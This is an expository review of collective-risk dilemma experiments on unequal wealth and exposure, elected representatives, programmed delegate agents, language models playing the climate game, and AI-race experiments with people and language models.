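The obvious way for six equally wealthy players to share a €120 threshold is to pay €20 each. They then pay the same amount and the same share of their wealth, and they finish with the same winnings. When wealth is unequal, these three ideas of fairness lead to different payments.

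*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a test of this with 324 visitors to a Barcelona fair in 2015, aged 11 to 73. They played the standard game at 90% risk. In some groups every player had €40, while in others the six players were randomly assigned €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60.

| Starting money | Equal payments | Same share of wealth | Equal final winnings | Average actual payment |
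|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 | €10 | €0 | about €14 |
| €30 | €20 | €15 | €10 | about €20 |
| €40 | €20 | €20 | €20 | over €20 |
| €50 | €20 | €25 | €30 | about €26 |
| €60 | €20 | €30 | €40 | about €28 |

Equal payments are no longer an equilibrium, because they would leave the poorest player with nothing, while that player could expect to keep €2 if nobody paid. The other two rules are equilibria, so the group cannot choose between them on self-interest alone.

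The players followed none of the three. The poorest gave 71% of their money on average and the richest 47%. The researchers classified 73% of the poorest players as giving more than a proportional share, compared with 19% of the richest. Two-thirds of all players agreed that people with more money should contribute more. But among the richest, for whom a proportional share would have been €3 a round, those who firmly held this view paid €2.60 and the others paid €3.05.

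All the groups reached the threshold, whether their members were equal or not, so the experiment cannot show whether inequality makes failure more likely. Players won €18.21 on average, which implies that a typical group paid about €131, €11 more than the threshold. Unlike the groups in 2008, these groups paid more than €12 a round from the start and slowed down only when they were close to the target. It is unclear why, but knowledge of the climate does not explain it, since 91% of the players failed a set of basic questions on the subject.

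The payment options may explain part of the burden on the poor. Everyone chose from the same amounts, up to €4 a round. A player with €20 who chose €2 every round would spend everything, while a player with €60 who did the same would spend a third. The richest players could give at most two-thirds of their money.

### Fair shares that do not add up

In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) asked players for their views on fairness before the game, rather than after it as in Barcelona. They recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four, with two richer players with £20 and two poorer players with £10. Each group had ten rounds to raise £30 or face a 50% risk of losing everything.

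At that risk, a self-interested player would pay at most half their money, which is £10 for a richer player and £5 for a poorer one. These limits add up to exactly the £30 target, so the group can reach it in equilibrium only if everyone pays half.

Players first had to work out correctly that the group needed an average of £7.50 from each member. They then named, on average, £7.50 as a fair total for a richer player and £4.04 for a poorer one. A group that paid these amounts would raise about £23 and miss the target. About 42% of players named amounts that would leave their group short, and 8% named amounts that would exceed the target.

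The average for richer players equals an even share of the target. Many people may have started from that even share and lowered it for poorer players without asking who would make up the difference. Agreeing on fair shares doesn't help a group reach the target if those shares add up to too little.

Players also disagreed about whether the rich or the poor should give a larger share of their wealth. Among the richer players, 32% named amounts that would take a larger share from the poor, compared with 15% of the poorer players. Amounts that would take a larger share from the rich were named by 23% of the poorer players and 7% of the richer ones. But the two groups' average amounts did not differ significantly, so self-serving views explain only part of the shortfall.

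Even so, 48 of the 60 groups succeeded, because players paid more than they had called fair. Richer players gave 48% of their money and poorer ones 62%. The poorer players also accounted for more of the difference between success and failure:

| Average share of wealth paid | Successful groups | Failed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Richer players | 49% (£9.88) | 41% (£8.12) |
| Poorer players | 68% (£6.78) | 40% (£4.00) |

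Success therefore made the groups more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount, inequality before any loss rose from 0.17 at the start to 0.30 in successful groups and 0.20 in failed ones.

As in the Barcelona experiment, all players had the same options, which here were £0, £0.75 or £1.50 a round. Choosing the middle amount every round would cost a poorer player 75% of their money and a richer player 37.5%. The experiment had no groups with equal wealth, so it shows how unequal groups shared the cost but not whether equal groups would have done better.

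### When the rich are also the safest

Unequal wealth does not by itself reduce the total that self-interested players would pay. It can do so if the poor also face most of the danger. Suppose that three players have €60 each, three have €20 each, and the average risk is 60%. If there is no limit on payments per round, the most they would pay is:

| Risk to each player | Each richer player | Each poorer player | Whole group |
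|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | €36 | €12 | €144 |
| 90% for the richer, 30% for the poorer | €54 | €6 | €180 |
| 30% for the richer, 90% for the poorer | €18 | €18 | €108 |

Six players with €40 each and a 60% risk would also pay up to €144 in total. The group falls short of €120 only in the last row, where most of the money belongs to players who have little reason to prevent the disaster, and the others can't afford to prevent it themselves.

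In 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West tested what happens when richer players face a higher risk of loss than poorer ones, and when they face a lower risk. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) reports that 87% of the groups succeeded when wealth was equal and 62% when only wealth was unequal. Groups did considerably worse still when the richer players also faced the lower risk. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the rich became more selfish when they were safer, though some were reluctant to contribute even when they faced the higher risk.

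Waichman and colleagues then ran their own experiment and found almost the opposite. They recruited 510 students in Kiel and Rostock, who played in groups of six with a threshold of €120. A group that fell short had a two-in-three chance of disaster. In the equal groups, everyone had €40 and would lose 75% of what they had left if disaster struck. In the other treatments, half the players differed from the rest in wealth, the share they would lose, or both.

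| Difference between players | Most that a self-interested group would pay | Groups that reached €120 | Share paid by the richer or less exposed half in successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €120 | 8 of 21 | n/a |
| Wealth: €48 or €32 | €120 | 12 of 21 | 61% |
| Loss: 90% or 60% | €120 | 14 of 21 | 48% |
| Both: €48 with a 60% loss, or €32 with a 90% loss | €115.20 | 13 of 22 | 60% |

The equal groups did worst, but the evidence that inequality helped is weak. The gap between the equal groups and those with unequal losses is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the other gaps are smaller. Still, the results count against the belief that inequality always does serious harm. When the poor also stood to lose a larger share, more than half of the groups reached the threshold, although self-interested players could not have done so.

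### How an obvious rule can hurt

Equal groups should find it easiest to agree, since they have an obvious rule that everyone pays the same, but Waichman and colleagues suggest that this rule also makes players less forgiving. If everyone is supposed to pay €20, anyone who pays less is plainly free-riding, and the others may refuse to cover for them. In an unequal group, people can honestly disagree about what each player owes, so a low payment causes less offence.

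The last round offers some support for this. Of the groups that could still reach the threshold when it began, 8 of 13 equal groups did so, compared with 39 of 43 unequal groups. Players in the equal groups seem to have come close and then refused to make the last few payments or failed to agree on them. However, the researchers had predicted that equal groups would do best, and they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. They did not ask players about anger at free-riders.

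Unequal exposure, unlike unequal wealth, did not displace the obvious rule of contributing equally. In the first round, exactly half the players in the groups with unequal losses paid €2, the same proportion as in the equal groups. Nobody paid an amount proportional to their possible loss. Eight of the 14 successful groups with unequal losses ended with a roughly equal split, even though a less exposed player who pays €20 keeps only €20 and could expect €24 if nobody paid. One explanation from Waichman and colleagues is that players who expect to prevent the disaster stop thinking about who would suffer most from it and see only a group of people with €40 each.

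Players with less to lose could still make their group fail by paying little. In the groups with unequal losses, the more exposed players paid similar amounts in the first round whether their group later succeeded or failed, but the less exposed players paid considerably more in the groups that succeeded. Where wealth was unequal, the richer players also paid more in the first round in the groups that succeeded. Players made these payments before seeing what the others would do, so low payments cannot have been a response to a group that was already failing.

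### Why the results conflict

Researchers have compared equal and unequal wealth in at least five experiments, including one by Thomas Brown and Stephan Kroll, whose results Waichman and colleagues report:

| Experiment | Success with equal wealth | Success with unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Burton-Chellew, May and West | 87% | 62% |
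| *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* | 24 of 24 | 26 of 26 |
| Brown and Kroll, known threshold and fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 8 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

Some of the disagreement could be due to chance, since a treatment with ten groups gives only a rough estimate, but differences in design probably explain more of it.

Inequality may matter mainly when a group gains little by succeeding, so that its members already have weak reasons to contribute. Waichman and colleagues deliberately set the payoffs so that a group earned no more on average by reaching the threshold than by paying nothing. In a pilot where success was worth more, nearly all groups succeeded in every treatment. In the Barcelona experiment, where success was also worth a good deal, inequality made no difference to whether groups succeeded.

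The origin of the inequality also varied. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment it came from the forced early payments, so the poorer players could say that the richer ones owed the group money. In the Barcelona and German experiments, players started with different amounts, and nobody could cite a past contribution.

Limits on payments may explain why the poor gave a larger share of their wealth in some experiments than in others. In the Barcelona and online experiments, every player chose from the same amounts. Waichman and colleagues let each player pay up to a tenth of their starting money in each round, so the rich could pay more per round than the poor. In their successful groups, the richer half held 60% of the money and made about 60% of the contributions. No experiment has compared the two kinds of limit directly, but we would expect this pattern if people choose a middling option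 from whatever range they see.

The two experiments on combined inequality also defined exposure differently. Burton-Chellew, May and West varied the chance of a loss, so a richer player might escape a disaster that ruined the others. In the German experiment, the disaster was equally likely for everyone and cost even the safest players 60% of their remaining money. The rich may be more willing to contribute if they know they cannot escape.

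### Safety that players have earned

Players who face a lower chance of loss than others do not always withhold contributions. In the 2025 paper *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues gave 164 people £10 each and put them in groups of four that had to raise £24. If a group failed, two of its members had a 50% chance of losing what they had left and the other two had a 90% chance. In 20 groups, the two members who did better in five minutes of mental arithmetic got the lower risk. In the other 21, a lottery decided who got it.

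Players with the lower risk paid £5.18 on average and the more exposed players paid £5.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the lower-risk players had been self-interested, they would have paid at most £5, less than the £6 equal share, and could have left the others to pay at least £7 each.

How players came by their risk mattered more. When a lottery assigned it, 16 of the 21 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 20 when it depended on how well players did at arithmetic. Both the safer and the more exposed players contributed more in the early rounds when the lottery decided. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who earn their safety feel entitled to it and may blame those who didn't, while people told they earned a bad position may be less willing to help the group.

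The researchers did not measure entitlement or blame, and the players' views on fairness show no evidence of either. Players named almost the same amounts as fair in both treatments, and the amounts added up to less than £22 in each. The result also needs replicating, because the researchers nearly doubled the sample after collecting the first 12 groups in each treatment, and 29% of the lottery players who gave a valid answer did not know afterwards that chance had set their risk.

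In the 2023 experiment on wealth, Malthouse and colleagues used the same arithmetic task and found no such effect. Groups succeeded 75% of the time whether players had earned their money or won it in a lottery, and 90% of the time when players did not know how their money had been assigned. These differences were not significant. The researchers suggest that people are less used to thinking about who deserves to be safe than about who deserves to be rich, and have less settled views on it.

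### Paying others to contribute

If contributing costs some players more than others, the group can save money by letting those with the lowest costs contribute more. Suppose each unit towards the threshold costs a richer player €2 and a poorer player €1. If the richer player pays the poorer one €1.50 to supply a unit on their behalf, both are 50 cents better off than if each had supplied their own.

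Greiff and Kempa (2023), in *Avoiding Catastrophic Climate Change*, tested transfers of this kind in a collective-risk game where contributing cost the rich more than the poor, as they assume cutting emissions costs rich countries more. Groups were more likely to reach the threshold when the rules allowed a vote on transfers. The rich contributed less and the poor more, the total cost fell, and both earned more. Transfers not tied to climate action may have helped groups succeed about as often, but at a higher cost.

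Poorer players therefore did more of the contributing, as in Barcelona and the online experiment on wealth, but here the richer players compensated them for it.

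## Representatives and artificial agents as players

Governments and companies act through representatives, who may lose their positions if the people they represent think they conceded too much. Governments and companies may also come to act through software, which either follows a plan fixed in advance or makes its own choices. Researchers have tested representatives and both kinds of software in the collective-risk game.

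### Representatives who face re-election

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) recruited 630 students at five German universities for *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. Each group played the game three times at 90% risk, with new money each time. Fifteen groups had six players who decided for themselves. Another 15 groups had 18 players who did the same, with a threshold of €360 to keep each player's fair share at €20.

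The remaining 15 groups also had 18 players and a threshold of €360, but the players formed six "countries" of three. One member of each country chose whether to pay €0, €6 or €12 a round from a joint €120, while the other two watched. If the group succeeded, the three split what their country had left.

A computer picked the representatives for the first game. Before the second and third games, each country voted on whether to keep its representative or elect another member. In most groups, members wrote short pledges before voting about how they would play, and only their own country could read them.

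| Who decided | Successful groups, game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 18 players | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Six representatives of 18 players | 5 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Voters can't have caused the poor start, because they had not yet chosen anyone. Representatives in the first game paid significantly less, relative to the threshold, than six players who decided for themselves. Milinski and colleagues attribute this to people becoming more competitive when they act for others who are watching. The gap in success rates is weaker evidence, since a difference of nine groups to five would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

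The elections then favoured representatives who paid little. After the first game, re-elected representatives had paid significantly less than those voted out. After the second game this difference was only a tendency, but candidates who promised to pay less than the others won more often than their share of the candidates would predict. These winners mostly kept their word, and in 34 of the 42 cases where voters re-elected a representative who had paid less than the fair share, that person did so again.

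Many voters preferred candidates whose pledges resembled their own. Players with selfish pledges gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and players with fair pledges gave 79% of theirs to fair ones. A selfish representative benefits a country as long as the other countries make up the difference. One who pays €42 instead of €60 leaves each member with €26 instead of €20. If all six countries elect such a representative, the pot holds €252 and the group misses the threshold.

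### Extortion

Milinski and colleagues argue that the selfish players were extortioners, not just free riders. They use the term for players who consistently pay less than the others, but in a way that makes it worthwhile for the others to cover the gap.

In their model, an extortioner pays a fixed fraction s of what the other players paid on average in the previous round. If the others pay more, so does the extortioner, but always less than they do. To reach a threshold T in a group of N players, each of the others must pay about:

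T / (N − 1 + s)

Suppose six players need €120 and s is one half. The other five must each pay about €21.80, while the extortioner pays about €10.90. At 90% risk, the five keep about €18 each if they go along with this, and would keep €4 each on average if they all refused to pay. Refusing would punish the extortioner but cost each of the five about €14.

A higher risk of catastrophe makes a group easier to exploit. If that risk is p, the others gain as a group by giving in as long as each pays no more than the expected loss from failure, 40p. In the standard game, this requires s, the extortioner's payment as a fraction of what each of the others pays, to be at least 3/p − 5. The extortioner can therefore pay nothing when the risk is 60% or more, but must pay at least 45% as much as each of the others at 55%, and at least as much as they do at 50%, which rules out extortion.

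Some of the results fit this account. Players who paid less than the fair share earned more than their partners, and they tended to behave the same way from one game to the next. The other players raised their payments over the three games, while the selfish players showed no significant increase. In 73 of the 135 games, the fair players covered the whole shortfall. In one group, for example, three players paid €16 less than their fair shares, and the other three paid €16 more.

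However, if a group reaches the threshold despite some low payments, other payments must have been high, so the fact that fair players covered the shortfall does not alone show that the selfish players caused them to do so. Milinski and colleagues looked for general signs of extortion but did not test whether players followed the model's rule of matching a fraction of what others paid. The fair players may instead have learned from earlier failures how much they had to contribute.

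The researchers conclude that extortion helps to prevent the disaster, but they compare extortioners with selfish players who do nothing to encourage others, not with groups in which everybody pays a fair share. Across the three games, groups with representatives paid significantly less than groups of six who decided for themselves. They reached the threshold somewhat more often than groups of 18 in the last two games, though that difference could be chance. In the groups of 18, higher payments by some players did not reliably make up for lower payments by others.

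### Smaller units that share one threshold

The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that the world should encourage efforts to limit climate change at many levels rather than rely on a single global agreement. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested this idea with nine players who needed €180 between them and faced a 90% risk. They interpret the results as support for Ostrom.

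In one treatment, all nine players acted as a single group. In others, they formed three teams of three, and each player saw what each teammate had paid but only the totals for the other teams. The teams shared one threshold and would suffer the same disaster, unlike the separate groups in Santos and Pacheco's model.

One treatment added a local reward, a refund for each member of a team that paid at least €52. The refund rose to €8 if the team paid its full €60, and it did not depend on whether the nine players reached €180. The instructions compared this to a community that builds an efficient heating plant and then saves on its bills.

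With the refund, paying is worthwhile if a player's two teammates also pay, whereas without it, paying is worthwhile only if enough of the other eight players do. Suppose that both teammates pay €20 and the other two teams pay nothing, so the wider effort fails. A player who also pays €20 can expect €10, from the €8 refund and a one-in-ten chance of keeping €20. A player who pays nothing can expect only €4. The experimenters supplied the refund money, so outside the experiment this remedy depends on each team gaining something of its own from its efforts.

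In another treatment, a team could vote after each of the first nine rounds to fine another team. A fine cost every member of the punishing team €0.50 and every member of the punished team €2. The money came from a separate account of €15 per player, so fines did not reduce what players could pay into the pot. Fines also could not fully remove the temptation to free-ride, because a player who paid nothing saved €20 and could lose at most €15 to fines.

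### Letting an agent play

A representative can change course during the game. In Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues' *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), people handed their decisions to a simple program before the first round and could not intervene afterwards. The study used the standard rules at 90% risk and compared the results with those of earlier Brussels groups that knew when the game would end.

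In one treatment, each person chose one of five agents. Three paid a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). The fourth paid only if the other five players had together paid at least 10 units in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had paid no more than 10. In a second treatment, people programmed their own agent by setting its first payment, a cut-off, and what it would pay when the others' total was above, at or below the cut-off. In a third, three people played directly alongside three agents taken from successful groups in the second treatment.

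| How people played | Groups that reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| Directly | 8 of 12 |
| Through an agent they chose | 13 of 15 |
| Through an agent they programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Directly, alongside three agents | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment, because people choose it with the group's goal in mind and can't abandon the plan later out of anger at someone else's low payment. Few people picked greedy agents. Of those who programmed their own, 31% had it pay 2 units every round, 41% had it pay more when others paid less, and only 8% had it pay nothing.

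Of the 23 groups that played entirely through agents, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. With so few groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Earnings were less equal when agents played. Most people said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agent were more willing to use one again.

Playing alongside agents brought no such gain. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

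### When people pick the wrong agent

People who commit to an agent may choose or program it badly. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, studied such mistakes in an evolutionary model at 90% risk. Each simulated player intends to follow one of five strategies similar to those of the ready-made agents. Players who act directly may make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate may pick the wrong agent or enter a wrong setting, after which the agent follows its program perfectly.

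Every kind of mistake reduced the success rate, but rare mistakes did more harm in direct play than in play through agents, because even a small chance of a mistake in each round allowed players who never contribute to spread through the population. Choosing a ready-made agent led to more success than direct play when the chance of a mistake was below about 45%. Programming an agent did so only below about 16%, since a wrong setting could affect the whole game. When simulated players could decide whether to delegate, most did so up to an error rate of about 38% with ready-made agents and 9% with programmed ones.

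These figures assume the same error rate for both ways of playing. People may well make more mistakes when they fill in a table of settings for situations they have not yet faced than when they choose a single payment. They can also notice a mistake during the game and correct it.

A larger experiment with people suggests that groups do worse without this chance to correct. In Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues' *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), 460 people played online in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 units, the fair share was again 20, and the risk was 50%. People either played directly or programmed an agent, which could respond to the others' average payment and switch to a second plan once the pot reached a chosen level.

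In this experiment, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the threshold in the first game, compared with 42 of the 71 that used agents. The difference was clearest when players could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round, with 91% of the direct groups succeeding compared with about half of the groups that used agents. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the success rates did not differ significantly.

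Groups that used agents contributed at least as much as groups that played directly, and significantly more with three options. But their totals varied widely, and one group's surplus could not cover another's shortfall. In the first game, the groups with agents raised 92 units on average towards a threshold of 80. People then reprogrammed their agents for an unexpected second game, and the average fell to just under 80, with many groups on either side of the target. People who played directly could see how much was missing and fill the gap.

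Agents did seem to help after a failure. People whose agents had failed to reach the threshold programmed them to contribute more in the second game. When people played directly, groups that had failed were less likely to succeed the next time than groups that had succeeded.

Agents did better only in the first experiment, which could be because the two experiments differed in group size, the number of settings, and other ways. The difference in risk may matter most. When the risk is 90%, reaching the threshold is worthwhile, and a fixed plan can keep anger or distrust from undermining the effort. At 50%, groups gain nothing on average by reaching the threshold, so they lose if their plan overshoots or narrowly misses it.

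### Language models

The agents in these experiments followed a few fixed rules. Language models can read the instructions and the history of the game and make a new choice each round, so they could in principle adapt to the risk and to their partners. Huynh and colleagues tested whether they adapt by running 3,950 games with five models under the standard rules.

The experiment used one production model from each of five providers, of the kind that companies might run in large numbers. Two were versions without extended reasoning. It tested a single game, in English, with ten runs in each condition, so the results may not hold in other settings or for more capable models.

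In the first set of games, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%. The fair share was 20 units.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Average payment at 10% and 90% risk | Games that reached the threshold, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
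| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

All the models except Grok 4.20 paid roughly the fair share at every risk above zero. By contrast, half of the human groups in 2008 succeeded at 90% risk and none did at 10%. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna paid about as much at zero risk as at any other level. A very cautious player might pay the fair share even when the risk is low, but neither caution nor concern for others can explain paying when there is no risk, since the payments then help nobody.

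The wording of the task explains part of this. The original prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target but not what each player should aim for. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording, which changed little, and then added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. With that addition, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid the fair share at 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and the fair share at 90%. Grok 4.20 still paid nearly everything it had.

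Some models could identify the better choice but did not act on it. In separate questions, the researchers asked whether a player would earn more on average by paying 2 units a round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments in the game hardly changed.

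### Why success among copies is weak evidence

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the threshold. When the risk was above 50%, they also achieved the best possible result for the group, because almost every copy contributed exactly 2 units in every round. This record could come from a model that weighed the risk and worked out the best joint plan, or from one that ignored the risk and always divided the target by the number of players and rounds. The division rule works when every partner is a copy that follows it, so games among such copies don't reveal its limits.

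The two kinds of model behave differently only when the fair share is the wrong amount to contribute, which happens when the risk is low or when a model's partners make contributing pointless. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed its 20 units even when the risk was low.

Huynh and colleagues created such partners by placing one copy of a model in a group with five scripted players. If the scripted players never contribute, the group cannot reach the threshold. If they always contribute 4 units, they reach it by themselves after six rounds. In both cases the model does best to contribute nothing, but none of the five models did so consistently. Across 1,000 games with various scripted partners, the models made the best choices in 186, and in all of those the best choice was to contribute the fair share.

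A sensible player might pay a little at first to find out what the others will do, but that reason no longer applies once further payments can't change the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna had mostly stopped paying by then. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, when playing with partners who never paid, each wasted another 11 or 12 units per game. The prompt listed past payments without adding them up, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste.

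### One missing payment in the last round

Mixed groups showed another weakness of a fixed rule. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When the pot was still one round of fair shares short of the target before the last round, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 0.1%.

Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite playing with one copy of Qwen3-235B reached the threshold in only 11 of 30 games. If everyone else pays exactly the fair share, one skipped payment leaves the pot at 118 units, just short of the threshold. Groups made up mostly of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 did better with the same partner because they paid more than the fair share.

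Altogether, 323 mixed groups that included Qwen3-235B failed. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of them would have succeeded if the model had paid 2 units each time it skipped the last round, with all other payments unchanged. The model skipped that round just as often when the group needed its payment as when it did not, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than to how much was in the pot.

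This habit depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, six copies of Qwen3-235B contributed 34.7 units each on average and reached the threshold, but they contributed so much more than they needed to that they earned less than before. Testing the model with only one prompt would have led to the wrong conclusion about how it plays with the other.

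Whether users would drop a model that makes its groups fail depends on what they compare it with. Within any one group, whoever pays least earns most. In a simulated population of six agents, which all played in the same group, imitation of higher earners therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, groups selected by imitation reached the threshold in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the models were picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents played in many different groups, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50% and 90% risk, because Qwen3-235B then also lost earnings from the failures it caused when it played with its own copies.

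## Experiments and models of races to build AI

Players who contribute in the collective-risk game give up only money, while a developer that slows down may also lose the race to a rival. Researchers have studied this pressure in an experiment with people, in the same game played by language models, and in mathematical models of rival firms and states. Their conclusions differ, mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about who suffers a disaster and how rivals can respond to each other.

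### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and put them in pairs. Each person played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

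| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after round 5 and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. At the 60% cap, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

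Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player who lost the race kept their small earnings however many Unsafe choices they had made, and no player's Unsafe choices exposed the rival to a setback. The experiment therefore tests whether people will gamble with their own winnings to keep up with a competitor. It had no shared catastrophe, so it doesn't test whether fear of one would hold them back.

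The incentives depended heavily on the cap. The table shows what a player would earn on average if each player made the same choice in every round:

| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so Unsafe play there is not a failure to cooperate. At the higher caps, both players would earn much more if they always chose Safe. If always Safe and always Unsafe were the only two plans, the race would be an assurance game.

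But players could mix their choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the 90% cap, this player faces a 10% risk and earns about 99 points on average, instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium, and a player who wants a safe race has to be ready to respond to an Unsafe move.

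At the 90% cap, the loser can even earn more than the winner. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points on average, with no risk of a setback. The winner can expect only 11.8. Losing the race would not protect a player from a shared disaster.

### What seemed to make people take risks

The analysis covered 338 people and the 2,888 choices they made from round 2 onwards. People chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at the 90% cap and 55.8% at the 60% cap, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would choose it less often at the 90% cap. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measure of their general attitude to risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, though the researchers had expected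 it to.

The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Participants at that cap chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than at either of the higher caps in a simple comparison of averages. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's averages and test statistics show that Unsafe play was highest at 10%.) The difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for partners' influence on each other and for participants' backgrounds. At the 10% cap, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap and 43% at the 90% cap.

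Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations, and the clearest was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the regression left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind was no longer associated with more Unsafe play. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the associations with the rival's move and with being behind both narrowly missed significance.

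The researchers conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. They may be right, but every participant had a rival and played for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave under less pressure. A treatment with a smaller prize or no rival would test this.

An evolutionary model in the same paper shows why copying a rival can make sense. It includes players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and two types who copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly imitate whoever earns most, Unsafe play is almost universal at the 10% and 60% caps and almost disappears at 90%. Unsafe play did not collapse like this among real people, and the model fits their behavior only if imitation is weak and players often change strategy at random.

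### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with language models and compared their choices with the human participants' choices. In the main comparison, copies of seven models played in pairs.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
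| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Cap on the risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Cap on the risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Cap on the risk |

The models differed from one another more than averages show, but each model's play varied less than the human group's. Pham and colleagues used a program to group races with similar sequences of moves, which gave 11 patterns. People produced all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

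A language model can also match the human average even when different factors drive its choices. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, had little effect on the model's.

Claude Opus 5 changed its choices with the cap much more than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, which is the better of the two constant plans for a pair at each cap. But it was playing against itself, as in the collective-risk games among copies, so at the 90% cap it almost never had to decide how to respond to a rival that chose Unsafe.

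The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very bold. In the seven models they tested this way, the boldest description raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one. Whoever writes a model's prompt may therefore largely decide how recklessly it races. Among human players, attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

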